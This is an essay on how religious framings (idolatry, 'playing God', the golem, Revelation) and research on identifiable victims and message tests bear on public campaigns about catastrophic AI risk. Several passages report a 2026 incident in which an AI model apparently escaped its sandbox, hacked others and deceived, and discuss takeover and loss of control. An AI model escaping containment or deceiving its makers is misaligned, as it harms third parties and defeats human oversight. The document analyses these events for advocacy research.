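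Aaron would make a better target for a campaign about AI companies. When Moses confronts him, he says that he threw the gold into the fire "and out came this calf", which Modern Reformation's *There Is No Breath in Them* quotes as an example of a leader making excuses. A company that blamed its model for behaving unexpectedly would be doing something similar. *Image and Artifact* rejects that defence outright and holds designers accountable to God for consequences they foresaw or should have foreseen. But this principle doesn't specify what a company should refrain from building. Moses burned the calf and ground it to powder, but neither Elrod nor the Vatican wants AI to be destroyed.

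Idolatry can also harm people. Colton Bernasol argues in The Christian Century's *The price of AI’s techno-religious promises* that society is sacrificing workers and the environment to AI. He could have cited the prophets, who condemned parents for burning their children as offerings. A sermon illustration published by Christianity Today warns that chatbots might ask their worshippers to do dangerous or destructive things. Those worshippers are still mostly hypothetical, while the workers Bernasol describes can be identified.

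The charge of idolatry is also easy to reverse. When an idol can be anything that people value too highly, each side can find one in the other's position. For example, a contributor to AI and Faith, a group that brings religious perspectives to the ethics of AI, accuses religious leaders of an "idolatry of tradition" when they defend fixed ideas about human uniqueness against new evidence.

### Believers who ask chatbots for advice

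Religious Americans seem to be more willing than others to consult chatbots about right and wrong. For *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, Zheng, Law and colleagues surveyed 348 people in March 2025 and another 347 that September. They measured religious behaviour by how often people prayed and attended services. The correlation between religious behaviour and asking a chatbot for moral advice was 0.31 in the first survey and 0.33 in the second, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Differences in age, education, income, social status and politics did not explain it.

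People who prayed and attended services more often also sought more moral advice from 13 other kinds of source, none of them religious or connected with AI, and this explained most of the relationship. They were also somewhat more likely to regard chatbots as trusted moral authorities, which explained a smaller part. In the second survey, Zheng and colleagues also measured how human-like people thought chatbots were and how much they deferred to authority in general. Neither helped to explain the result once the other factors were included.

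Adding a chatbot to a long list of advisers doesn't look much like worshipping the golden calf, because it doesn't put the chatbot in God's place. Treating the chatbot as a moral authority comes closer. The surveys cannot show that religion causes people to consult chatbots, and they included no questions about catastrophic risk. Zheng and colleagues also mention earlier research in which robot preachers weakened people's religious commitment, so believers may respond differently when a machine takes over a religious role.

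Life, Hope & Truth's *When AI Becomes an Idol* reports that one in three Christians consider spiritual advice from a chatbot as reliable as a pastor's. According to The Washington Stand, a third of the most committed churchgoers want guidance about AI from the pulpit, but only one in eight pastors feels prepared to give it. A preacher who raised the subject would probably find an audience, but the surveys do not show whether calling AI an idol would change that audience's behavior.

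Critics of a chatbot on Catholic.com succeeded more quickly. The site had presented the chatbot as a priest, and after a public backlash it removed the clerical title within two days. The critics could point to a specific act by an organisation that could reverse it and cared what Catholics thought, so they did not need a general theory of idolatry.

### What "playing God" can mean

On 16 October 2026 the Indian theologian Vinay Samuel, a founder of the Oxford Centre for Mission Studies, gave a paper at an online meeting of the Evangelical Fellowship of India. Christian Daily International's *AI cannot become conscious, Indian theologian Vinay Samuel argues* reports that he warned that AI-driven technology had revived an ancient human urge "to play God". He also said that making tools had been part of God's design for people since creation, but that technology was now in danger of ruling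 the people it was meant to serve.

"Playing God" is a familiar accusation, but people use it for at least three different objections:

| Meaning | Why it would be wrong | What would answer the objection |
|---|---|---|
| Usurping God's role | Some decisions, such as who lives and who dies, belong to God | Leaving those decisions to God |
| Acting without God's wisdom | People have the power to change the world but cannot foresee the results | More knowledge, testing and caution |
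| Crossing a fixed limit | God has forbidden the thing itself | Only stopping |

The case for a permanent ban on superintelligence depends on a fixed limit to what humans may do, which is hard to establish from a Bible that never mentions thinking machines. Concern about wisdom fits the case for caution better, and people without religion can share it. RAND's *Are AI Companies Actually Ready to Play God?* (2025) is a secular example, but its title leaves open the possibility that the companies could become ready. If the objection is that they aren't ready, a company could answer it by running more tests. People who object to usurping God's role have to say which decisions are his, and Christians have changed their minds about that before. For example, doctors who keep very premature babies alive make choices that earlier generations left to God.

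A writer for The Methodist Church in Singapore is more specific, and condemns the desire to create sentient beings as hubris. But the same writer thinks that people who talk about AI "becoming" anything are speaking metaphorically, and Samuel argues that AI cannot become conscious in the way that humans are. If machines cannot become sentient, no company can create a sentient being, and critics can condemn only the ambition to do so. As with the builders of Babel, outsiders cannot easily see that ambition.

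Some people in the industry apparently describe their ambitions in religious terms. Creative Good (2026) quotes a *New York Times* report from May 2026 in which the head of an AI company said that people in San Francisco were "matter-of-factly" talking about building a "machine God". A preacher could use the remark to show that the accusation has some basis. But it is one executive's description of what other people say, and a company without that ambition could build the same system.

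Other Christians defend invention as a way of sharing in God's work. According to The Gospel Coalition's *Faith and Faithfulness in a World Redefined by Technology*, human creativity reflects the image of God, and innovators accept his invitation to cultivate and tend the world. *Antiqua et Nova* describes technological progress as part of God's plan for creation. Mind Matters' *AI as Refashioned Religion* (2023) summarises an article in which the journalist Sigal Samuel traces this view of invention to medieval Catholics, who thought people reflected God by making things. She also discusses the French Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, who believed that evolution, with help from technology, would bring about the kingdom of God.

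These arguments justify making things in general, and few people who accept them think that everything is permitted. *Image and Artifact* says that people imitate their maker when they make things lawfully, but also that "not everything that can be made ought to be made". Vinay Samuel also holds both views. Neither view helps much in deciding whether to train a particular AI system, much as Christians who agreed about stewardship still disagreed about carbon dioxide.

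Samuel also made a comparison that fits catastrophic AI risk better, between reports of AI systems breaking the rules set for them and the Bible's story of how people first disobeyed God. Vijayesh Lal, who leads the Evangelical Fellowship of India, makes a related argument in Christian Daily International's *As AI emerges we should not be surprised*. He thinks AI's creators are struggling to control it partly because they made it in humanity's image, so its faults are largely human faults.

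Christians believe that the creatures of a perfect God disobeyed him, so they have some reason to doubt that fallible engineers will keep control of their own creations. But disobedience in Genesis requires a will, and *Image and Artifact* denies that machines can obey or sin. The comparison therefore works best as a warning to makers that doesn't imply the machine is guilty. It is also awkward for anyone who wants to stop AI development, because God created Adam despite knowing the risk.

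### The golem and the human trustee

The golem of Jewish folklore resembles a dangerous AI system more closely than any idol does. It is a man of clay whom a rabbi brings to life with sacred Hebrew letters. Rabbi Judah Loew of Prague is said to have made the most famous one in the sixteenth century to protect the city's Jews from pogroms, and Kennedy includes it among the forerunners of AI in *Theology Encounters Technology*. *Image and Artifact* points out that nineteenth-century writers largely created the Loew story, although the golem itself goes back to medieval Jewish mysticism.

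Gershom Scholem, the historian of Jewish mysticism whom the statement cites for this, had already applied the golem legend to computers in 1965. He ended his speech at the dedication of an Israeli computer named Golem by telling the machine and its creator to develop peacefully and not destroy the world.

In popular versions of the Prague story, the golem runs wild and the rabbi has to remove the sacred name that keeps it alive. He built it for a good reason, nobody worships it, and it has real power. The story suggests a demand that nobody build a machine they cannot switch off. *Image and Artifact* draws a different lesson from it, that giving life is reserved to God. A campaigner who wanted to talk about control would have to emphasise the rabbi's struggle to stop the golem instead. The story also lacks the authority of scripture, and many Christians know it vaguely if at all.

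Islam has ideas close to stewardship and idolatry. In the Quran (2:30), God announces that he will place a *khalifa* on earth, which translators render as successor, deputy or trustee. In 33:72, the heavens, the earth and the mountains refuse a trust that human beings then accept. A Muslim speaker could argue from these verses that AI developers must answer to God for how they use their power. Anyone who treated AI as divine would commit *shirk*, the sin of associating others with God. But the prohibition of *shirk*, like the biblical ban on idols, does not settle whether a company may build a dangerous machine that nobody worships.

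### AI in the Book of Revelation

Joseph Hutchinson, the pastor of a Baptist church in Orangeburg, South Carolina, began a Sunday sermon with the Book of Revelation and then explained how AI would fit into the end times. "AI wants to be God," he told his congregation of about 150. Higgins (2026) reported the sermon in *AI Has a God Problem*, published in The Wall Street Journal in October. Hutchinson said that questions from his congregation had prompted the sermon, and that in roughly 50 years of preaching he had heard more anxiety about AI than about anything else, including wars and the economy.

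Revelation 13 describes a beast that rules the world and an image of it that can speak. Those who refuse to worship the image are killed, and nobody can buy or sell without the beast's mark. *Antiqua et Nova* cross-references the speaking image when it discusses AI's apparent ability to talk. *AI-dolatry*, a post on the website of the pastor Douglas Wilson, prints the psalm about silent idols next to the verse about buying and selling. It opens with advice from a character in C. S. Lewis's Narnia stories to "feel for your hatchet" when you meet something that is going to be human and isn't yet.

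The image in this text speaks and people die, so the text avoids the main weakness of the idolatry passages. But the beast wants worship and obedience, so the story fits a government that controls people through surveillance and digital payments better than a machine whose makers have accidentally lost control of it. Believers who follow the text must also refuse the mark and endure the consequences, which they could do without asking legislators for anything.

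Hutchinson's remarks suggest that prophecy may encourage people to wait. He told Higgins that when others predict doom and despair, people conclude that "the preacher must have been right, and the Bible must be right". If bad news about AI confirms scripture, believers may see little reason to prevent it, and some may think that doing so would mean resisting God's plan. Yet Higgins presents the churches as a growing political problem for AI companies, and quotes an observer who says that they are good at giving people a vehicle for advocacy. A frightened congregation could campaign about AI whatever it believed about the end of the world.

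The climate studies are inconclusive. Djupe and Burge's survey found that expecting the end soon made little difference, while Kane and Perry found that people were less concerned after a message that God controls the Earth than after one that humans do. A preacher who discusses Revelation may therefore discourage action more by saying that God is in control than by saying that the end is near.

Other prophecies in the Bible are calls to act. Jonah announces that Nineveh will fall in forty days, its people repent, and God spares the city, which angers Jonah. In Ezekiel 33, a watchman who sees an army coming and fails to blow his trumpet is held responsible for the deaths that follow. These passages suit warnings of catastrophe better than Revelation does, because the disaster is avoidable and somebody has a duty to speak. They also show that a warning can be worthwhile even if the disaster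 never happens.

Some Christian leaders call for action on AI without referring to the end times. Kim (2026), in *A Christian Vision for the Future of AI*, writes that "we must shape AI before it shapes us". Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals, joined leaders of several faiths at the Vatican in October 2025 to sign a statement of five ethical principles for AI. *Image and Artifact* denies that history follows an "impersonal technological inevitability". By contrast, ERLC's *The Work of Our Hands*, a guide from the Southern Baptists' public policy agency, says that AI "is here to stay" and advises Christians to engage with it wisely. This may be good advice for a family, but a campaign against superintelligence would dispute the premise that AI is here to stay.

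People can also use Revelation to oppose regulation. *The Pope and AI*, a blog post, argues that the beast conquers by coercion while Christ, the Lamb, conquers through people who tell the truth and accept suffering. The post accepts that AI is dangerous but calls control by a central authority "a beast-shaped solution to a beast-shaped problem". This objection would presumably apply even more strongly to a worldwide treaty with inspectors. Supporters of a treaty could reply with Romans 13, where Paul says that God gives rulers authority to punish wrongdoers. Most churches also already accept that governments may restrict dangerous things.

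Prophetic language may also make warnings about AI less credible to nonreligious people. *Building God, Fearing Doom* (Woodward, 2026) introduces a podcast about the ideas of salvation and extinction that already circulate in Silicon Valley. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) compares predictions of an AI catastrophe with Jewish and Christian accounts of the end. In both, a prophet warns a flawed world, a time of suffering leads to a crisis that threatens everyone, and a rescuer brings about a perfect age. In the AI version, the rescuer is the researcher who makes superintelligence safe. Thelot notes that Wikipedia lists more than 200 predictions of the apocalypse, and concludes that the AI warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of ancient anxieties.

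Warnings about AI do resemble end-times prophecy, but the resemblance does not prove them false. Thelot's own outline of the pattern includes scientists who divert an asteroid at the last moment, yet whether an astronomer was right to report an asteroid on course for Earth would depend on its orbit. The failed predictions are a good reason to distrust anyone who claims to know the date, but they are weak evidence against arguments that depend on how AI systems behave, which researchers can test. Still, a preacher who says Revelation foretells AI makes it easier for sceptics to treat those arguments as one more prophecy.

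## Whether AI risk has an identifiable victim

A preacher who compares AI to a golem or a beast still has to say whom it hurts, and so far no AI catastrophe has hurt anyone. Debt campaigners could talk about Joao, and opponents of abortion could show photographs of a foetus, but an AI catastrophe lies in the future and has no survivors to testify. It also threatens everyone, so no group can say that it in particular is being wronged. Campaigners cannot wait for the first victims, because the people who worry most think the first such disaster could also be the last. Catastrophic AI risk therefore seems a very poor fit for Keck and Sikkink's standard of bodily harm and a short causal chain.

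The objection assumes that people need to picture a victim before they will act, and that AI risk has no victim they can picture. Psychologists have tested the first assumption for more than twenty years, and their early results were much stronger than their later ones.

### The experiments on identifiable victims

The identifiable victim effect is the tendency to help a particular person more readily than a larger number of people who appear only as statistics. The effect is hard to isolate because a particular person usually comes with a face or a story, and people may be responding to those details. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, removed the details. In a laboratory game, participants who had kept their money could give some of it to others who had lost theirs. They gave more when the experimenters had already picked the recipient's number than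 when the experimenters were about to pick it, although participants could learn nothing about the person from the number.

People gave more to Habitat for Humanity, a charity that builds houses for poor families, when told that the family "has been selected" than when told that it "will be selected", even though neither group learned which family it was. This is discouraging for anyone who warns about a future danger, because nobody can yet identify its victims.

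The best-known experiments involve a seven-year-old girl from Mali called Rokia. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) paid people at a Pennsylvania university $5 to fill in an unrelated survey, then invited them to give some of the money to Save the Children. In one experiment with 159 people, some saw Rokia's picture and read about her, some read figures about food shortages affecting millions of Africans, and some got both.

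| What participants read | Average donation |
|---|---|
| Statistics | $1.14 |
| Rokia's story | $2.38 |
| Rokia's story and the statistics | $1.43 |

In another experiment, the researchers explained the identifiable victim effect to half of the 121 participants before asking for money. Average gifts to Rokia fell from $2.83 to $1.36, while gifts in response to the statistics hardly changed. Thinking about the numbers apparently made people care less about the girl without making them care more about everyone else. A campaigner who introduced a bereaved mother and then quoted the probability of human extinction might get the same result.

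Other researchers have struggled to reproduce these findings. A 2016 meta-analysis of 41 effects from 22 experiments found an average correlation of only 0.05 between seeing an identified victim and helping. The effect seemed reliable mainly for certain appeals, such as those with a photograph of a child in poverty. Maier, Wong and Feldman later repeated the Rokia research and found no effect, and FORRT's register of replications lists the result as a failed replication in its entry *Sympathy and callousness*. The three researchers also reanalysed the pooled studies to allow for journals' preference for positive results, which reduced the correlation to 0.002. According to Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth*, this kind of reanalysis can pull a real effect towards zero, so a tiny estimate does not prove that there is no effect.

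The later evidence doesn't depend on that one method, though. Another team showed 1,835 Americans an appeal for either one sick child or eight, with or without names and pictures. Neither the number of children nor the identifying details affected how much people were willing to give. Lake (2026), in *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate*, describes a review at VU Amsterdam in which the identifiable victim effect did not hold up in field experiments. Some researchers still find it. In *Giving farm animals a name and a face* (2024), identifying a runaway calf increased the real money meat-eaters gave to save it from slaughter, but only when there was a single calf.

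Campaigners usually want political support rather than donations, and *The elusive power of the individual victim* reports no difference in people's support for a policy whether there was one victim or many. In several experiments in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, an identified child made people feel more emotion without making them more willing to donate. In one of these experiments, participants read either a description of a hospital's work or a letter from parents to a child who had died of cancer. Those who read the letter were more moved but less willing to give.

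So a cause without an identifiable victim is at much less of a disadvantage than the early experiments suggested. But that is not a reason for campaigners to rely on calculations of effectiveness instead. Hornsey, Spence and Chapman found that people who considered a charity effective tended to give more, with a correlation of 0.42, but giving hardly changed when experimenters changed how effective a charity seemed (0.03).

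These studies mostly asked people to help strangers. An AI catastrophe could also kill the people hearing the appeal and everyone they love. Small and colleagues describe a related tendency to respond to the proportion of a group that dies, so that ten deaths in a community of 200 cause far more concern than ten deaths in a country of many millions. Extinction would kill the whole group, so on that basis no warning should be more alarming, provided that people believe it.

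The story of Jonah and Nineveh ends with Jonah caring more about one victim than about many. He is upset that a plant that shaded him has withered. God asks why, if Jonah pities a plant, he should not pity a city of more than 120,000 people. A preacher could use this passage to encourage a congregation to care about people it cannot picture.

### Markowitz and Shariff's six reasons

Climate change also has diffuse causes and many future victims. In 2012 the psychologists Markowitz and Shariff gave six reasons why it rarely feels like a moral wrong, even to people who accept the science. Only some of their reasons apply fully to AI.

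Climate change is complicated and abstract, so people have to reason their way to concern, and this is at least as true of catastrophic AI risk. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody has experienced anything like an AI takeover. The 1983 television film *The Day After* affected opinion about nuclear war although no such war had happened. The paper attributes this to people having seen pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and to many millions having lived through the bombing of other cities. Harald Bretschneider, who had survived the bombing of Dresden, did not have to imagine what a war would be like. People can picture a rogue AI only from films, and Trippenbach and colleagues fear that films make the danger look like fantasy.

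Uncertainty about the climate encourages wishful thinking, and experts disagree even more about AI, so a listener who wants to hope for the best can easily find an expert who agrees. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%.

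Markowitz and Shariff's point about unintended harm applies only partly. A catastrophe caused by a company losing control of its AI systems would be an accident. But people blame someone who knows about a danger and carries on regardless, and the heads of several AI companies have warned about this danger themselves. A catastrophe caused by terrorists or an army would be intentional.

The other three reasons are weaker for AI. One is guilt. People whose cars and heating contribute to global warming tend to defend themselves against blame, but someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe has little reason to feel responsible for superintelligence. Another is partisanship, which had not yet taken hold in October 2025, when the website Clearer Thinking surveyed 403 Americans about 16 possible dangers of AI. Travis M.'s *Study Report* found that neither conservatives nor progressives were more concerned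 overall, although conservatives worried somewhat less about inequality and bias. AI risk could still become a partisan issue, as climate change did.

The last reason is that many victims of climate change live far away or have not been born, and people care less about outsiders. An AI catastrophe has no agreed date, but people who warn of one often expect it within their audience's lifetime, and it would also affect rich countries. The main obstacles with AI risk are therefore abstraction and uncertainty, which make the danger hard to believe in rather than reduce sympathy for its victims.

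### Children, workers and hacked companies

AI has already harmed people whom an audience can picture. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, and Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots. Their families sued the companies behind the chatbots, and in September 2025 Setzer's mother and Raine's father testified before a Senate subcommittee. These cases have much that catastrophic risk lacks: a named child, a grieving parent who can speak, and a company that can change its product. The companies can still dispute how far a chatbot caused a death, but the causal chain is short and easy to follow.

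Trippenbach and colleagues examined worldwide Google searches from August 2021 to September 2025 and found that searches for "AI suicide" rose sharply after news coverage of each boy's death. Searches for "AI regulation" had stayed near zero through the 2023 statement on extinction signed by leading AI scientists and executives, and through the British government's AI safety summit later that year, but they rose in August 2025 with the news about Raine. Search data are volatile, as the researchers acknowledge, and searching for a topic takes much less commitment than writing to a legislator. But parents were already worried before that news. In a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, 69% of parents were concerned about their children forming a romantic relationship with an AI.

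Displaced workers are more numerous but harder to identify. An employer who cuts jobs can give several reasons besides AI, and a graduate who never gets an interview may not know that AI now does the work. In the same survey, 57% of people were concerned about AI's effect on jobs. Many people in the accompanying focus groups talked about respect and being replaceable as well as wages, which suits churches that have defended the dignity of workers since *Rerum Novarum*. But people seldom saw their own job as a political matter and tended to think it was up to them to retrain.

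The intrusions by AI agents in 2026 produced a different sort of victim. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes how an OpenAI model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment where the company was testing it, then hacked others and engaged in deception. The case became known by the name of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Few people will grieve for a hosting company, but the incident gives campaigners evidence for their argument. It resembles catastrophic risk much more closely than the chatbot deaths do, because a system broke out of its makers' control and attacked somebody else.

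### What the message tests found

Trippenbach and colleagues ran the most direct test of which dangers move people to act. The study came from the Seismic Foundation, which wants more public pressure for AI regulation, with co-authors at Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they showed 1,063 Americans messages about AI and asked which would make them most likely to take an action such as signing a petition. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages each time.

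Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children, which were also the most consistent. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well. Inequality and mental health did poorly, and existential risk came last. It ranked last or second to last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

This ranking is relative, so the message that comes last may still persuade people when they hear it alone. Three messages are also a small sample of a theme, and a single unpopular line about an AI therapist lowered the whole mental health score. Weapons of mass destruction are also a form of catastrophic AI risk if people use AI to build or deploy them. The middling result for these weapons suggests that respondents did not reject every large-scale danger, and that they responded better when they could picture a weapon and someone using it.

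Clearer Thinking's survey asked how much people worried and did not ask what would make them act. Participants rated each danger from 0 (not at all concerned) to 4 (extremely concerned), and Travis M. ranked the averages:

| Rank | Danger |
|---|---|
| 1 | Misinformation, including deepfakes |
| 2 | Scams and manipulation |
| 3 | Authoritarian control |
| 4 | Loss of jobs |
| 5 | Concentration of power |
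| 6 | Autonomous weapons |
| 7 | Humans ceding more and more control to AI |
| 13 | Superintelligence |
| 15 | Relationships with AI |
| 16 | Suffering by AI systems |

Superintelligence again ranked low, but its average was still above 2 ("somewhat concerned"), and many of the differences in the middle of the ranking were too small to be reliable. Gradually giving up control to machines ranked higher, although it could lead to the same outcome. Clearer Thinking's question about relationships with AI mostly described adults who fall in love with chatbots, not children's safety, so its low rank doesn't contradict the success of the messages about children. People seem to worry more about children than about companionship in general.

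The survey also found that participants who were more religious were slightly more concerned about relationships with AI (a correlation of 0.19). People who called themselves spiritual were somewhat more concerned about superintelligence (0.20) and autonomous weapons (0.25). These correlations are small, but they do not suggest that believers are especially hard to interest in catastrophe.

Researchers are less sure why messages about extinction do badly. Trippenbach and colleagues think that reminders of death make people defensive, and that people engage best with things that affect them personally. They say they have no direct evidence that either mechanism applies to AI, and other psychologists have had trouble replicating the basic experiments on reminders of death. An explanation based on self-interest also doesn't fit well with Clearer Thinking's survey, in which 43% of participants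 were more worried about AI's effects on society than on their own lives, and only 2.4% were more worried about themselves.

The Harvard audience is another reason for doubt. Of the 89 people who answered both surveys, 35 changed their estimate of the risk after roughly an hour of talk about extinction, and 29 of them raised it. This self-selected audience may be unusually willing to think about death, but the subject evidently does not repel everyone.

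### Whether help for today's victims would prevent a catastrophe

If jobs and children move people most, campaigners will be tempted to talk about little else. But a remedy for a present harm may do nothing about a catastrophe. A legislature could keep children off companion chatbots and pay generous benefits to displaced workers while still letting laboratories train any system they liked. Similarly, the campaign against partial-birth abortion won a popular ban that probably prevented few abortions.

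Trippenbach and colleagues reply that some remedies serve both purposes. They list several that lawmakers might introduce because of the chatbot suicides:

- safety testing before a company releases a system
- independent audits
- legal liability for harm
- transparency rules and protection for whistleblowers

A government that required these things would need inspectors, technical staff and legal powers, which it could later use against larger dangers. The researchers compare this to how separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy merged into a single cause, "the environment".

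The argument is stronger for some items on the list than for others. Protecting whistleblowers helps regardless of what they reveal. Testing transfers less easily, because an inspector who learns how a chatbot answers a suicidal teenager learns little about whether the same model would try to escape its makers' control. The argument is weakest for liability, because a court can compensate a bereaved family but could not compensate anyone after a disaster that destroyed civilisation, although the fear of lawsuits might make companies more careful in general.

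Trippenbach and colleagues warn that a campaign could stall at age limits or symbolic bans before winning the larger reforms, because these measures might satisfy the public without giving regulators any real power. To avoid this, campaigners would have to present each harm as evidence that the whole industry needs oversight, and keep asking for more reforms after their first success.

Participants in Engagious's focus groups supported six policies whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. The policies included government tests of AI systems for risks, mandatory reporting of worrying incidents, and a "kill switch" to turn a system off in a crisis. A kill switch has little to do with jobs or children, so people can apparently approve of a safeguard against loss of control without accepting that disaster is likely. But participants did not have to act on their approval, and conservatives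 accepted regulation only grudgingly.

Someone whose real fear is extinction but who speaks only about dead teenagers may also seem dishonest and be accused of exploiting their deaths, which would damage the campaign's credibility. A speaker can avoid this by talking openly about both extinction and the harm to teenagers.

### Whether the events of 2026 changed the pattern

The two surveys date from October 2025, before the Hugging Face incident. Engagious happened to be running dial tests of messages when the details came out. Participants in these tests turn a dial as they listen, to show researchers which sentences they like. Engagious ran one round on 28 and 29 July 2026 and another on 13 and 20 August, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

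In the first round, participants heard that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings in the script with a simple account of the Hugging Face incident. Participants no longer saw the danger as scaremongering, and many were horrified. They began to mention *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and other science fiction, so the films that Trippenbach and colleagues distrust may have helped once people had a real case to connect them to.

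Engagious had expected that starting with present harms would win people's trust before the discussion moved on to catastrophe. It still recommends that order, but found that present harms alone did not make the larger danger plausible. Participants needed a real example of an AI system doing something like it. This fits Snow and Benford's point about evidence and suggests that disbelief is a bigger obstacle than indifference.

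But the evidence is thin. Engagious does not say who paid for the tests, how many people took part or how large the effect was. It changed other parts of the script between rounds, for example by adding an argument that AI is "dehumanizing" and acknowledging that the risks sound like Hollywood. It also did not ask participants to rank catastrophe against jobs and children, so existential risk might still come last in a repeat of the 2025 study.

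Most participants had not heard of the incident before they arrived, so the event itself had done little to change their minds, and somebody had to explain it to them in plain words. Detail alone would probably not have been enough. Clearer Thinking gave half its participants longer descriptions of each danger, and their concern was only 0.14 points higher on the five-point scale, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Many of those descriptions contained real examples, but the one on superintelligence had to ask readers to imagine a machine that did not exist.

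### A campaign against weapons that did not yet exist

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots is the clearest evidence that activists can start without a victim. It began outside the British Parliament in April 2013 and demanded a ban on fully autonomous weapons, which would choose and attack targets without a human decision. In World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy*, the political scientist Charli Carpenter observes that the campaigners wanted to ban weapons that nobody had built yet and the public barely knew about. They could instead have chosen depleted uranium munitions, which are said to have damaged the health of thousands of people in war zones, or remotely piloted drones, which already worried the public.

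A small group of specialists had been raising the issue of autonomous weapons since 2004, but other organisations virtually ignored it until Human Rights Watch published a report calling for a ban in 2012. Within a month, nine well-known organisations had joined the campaign's steering committee. The campaign had 29 members by mid-May 2013, and governments were discussing the weapons at the United Nations in 2014. The weapons had no more victims in 2013 than in 2004, so a lack of victims cannot explain the years of neglect. Support from one influential organisation brought in the others, much as Bob's account of human rights campaigns would predict. Support from a large church might draw other organisations to catastrophic AI risk in the same way.

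The comparison between AI risk and the campaign against autonomous weapons has limits. People expected that campaign to follow the landmine ban, so it could borrow a model that had worked. Anyone can imagine a machine shooting a person, but the people who warn about superintelligence disagree about how it would kill anybody. The campaigners were asking governments to forbid one kind of machine, while AI companies sell general systems that millions of people already find useful. The United Nations has discussed autonomous weapons, but there was no treaty banning them in 2025, when the Vatican was still repeating Pope Francis's call for one.

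Autonomous weapons have meanwhile become much less hypothetical. Clearer Thinking's description of the danger mentions autonomous drones in the war in Ukraine, and its participants ranked such weapons seven places above superintelligence. The weapons may therefore now be harming people, more than ten years after activists first warned about them. These victims will be hard to identify, because naming one requires showing that a machine chose the target, rather than the soldier who launched it.

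## Which act religious critics of AI condemn and what they demand

In 2013, the campaigners against killer robots had no victims to show, but they opposed one specific act, letting a machine decide to kill somebody. Religious critics of AI condemn a wider range of acts, sometimes several in one document. Different people commit these acts, and only some of the acts could lead to a catastrophe.

| Act | Who commits it | Do they intend harm? | Does a believer who uses AI take part? |
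|---|---|---|---|
| Training a system its makers cannot control | A few companies | No, though some of their leaders have warned of the danger | A little, as a paying customer |
| Racing to build AI before rivals do | Companies and governments together | No | A little, by rewarding whoever is ahead |
| Releasing a system that may be unsafe | A company's executives | Rarely | Yes, by using it |
| Letting a machine decide whom to kill or imprison | Armies, police forces and courts | Armies do | Hardly, except as a citizen and taxpayer |
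| Treating a machine as a person | Users, and companies that design it to seem like one | No | Yes, directly |

### Training, racing and releasing

Training is the act most closely tied to catastrophic AI risk, because a company that builds a system it cannot control creates a danger even if it never sells the system. Only a few people are responsible, and they could stop. But they do not mean to hurt anybody, which makes the wrong harder to see, as with climate change.

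The Bible condemns some unintended harm. Under Exodus 21:29, a man who knows that his ox gores people and fails to pen it in is guilty if it kills someone. Deuteronomy 22:8 requires anyone who builds a house to put a low wall around the roof so that nobody falls off. Both laws concern carelessness about a known danger, and the second applies before anyone is hurt. They would suit a sermon on AI training better than the story of Babel does because they apply regardless of motive, but far fewer people know these laws.

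After AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, it became harder for a company to claim that it does not know its system is dangerous. Evangelicals Now's *AI takeover* reports that Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote afterwards that within a year more capable agents with "a similar level of misalignment" could hypothetically take over the entire internet. Having given that warning himself, he can hardly plead ignorance, as the owner of a dangerous ox might if nobody had warned him.

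It is harder to blame anyone in particular for racing. Pope Leo called on the heads of AI companies to end the race, as the campaign group PauseAI noted approvingly in *Let's disarm AI, says Pope Leo*. Gina Christian (2026) reports in *Experts* that by September 2026 company heads Amodei, Altman and Musk had all agreed that AI development should slow down, and that nearly 1,400 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to support an international effort to pace the automated development of AI. One of the two Catholic specialists she interviewed, who runs the company behind a Catholic chatbot, called the warnings "reasonable" and "overdue".

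Each company can say, perhaps sincerely, that it would slow down if the others did. A critic could more fairly blame whoever refuses an agreement that the rest would accept. Refusing is a definite act, and governments can do it as well as companies.

Release is the easiest of the three to observe, because it happens on a particular day. In May 2026 more than 60 allies of President Trump, including Steve Bannon, asked him to test and approve the most powerful AI models before companies release them, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Their letter was more definite than most of the religious ones, though it was not itself religious. The weakness of focusing on release is that some dangers arise earlier, as they did in the Hugging Face incident.

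### Delegating decisions and treating machines as people

Religious leaders are most confident when they condemn machines that kill. Kristine Torjesen, president of BioLogos, a faith and science organisation, wants countries to ban the use of AI "to autonomously wage war". A cross-faith group asked the leaders of the Senate and House Armed Services Committees for enforceable rules to keep lethal force under human control, as Rocco reports in *Faith Leaders Urge Congress to Establish Guardrails on AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons*. In August 2026, religious groups were also renewing their calls for nuclear disarmament as AI entered nuclear weapons systems, according to Letman (2026) in *Faith Leaders Collectively Raise Alarm as AI and Nuclear Weapons Systems Merge*.

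When an army lets a machine decide whom to kill, the act is plain, the killing is intended, and few churchgoers have any part in it. The same reasoning applies to a judge who lets a program decide a prisoner's sentence, because a human being should answer for both decisions. But a ban on delegating such decisions would cover only part of catastrophic AI risk. It would apply to sentencing software, which is unlikely to destroy civilisation, but not to a system that escaped from a laboratory, which could do harm without anyone delegating a decision to it.

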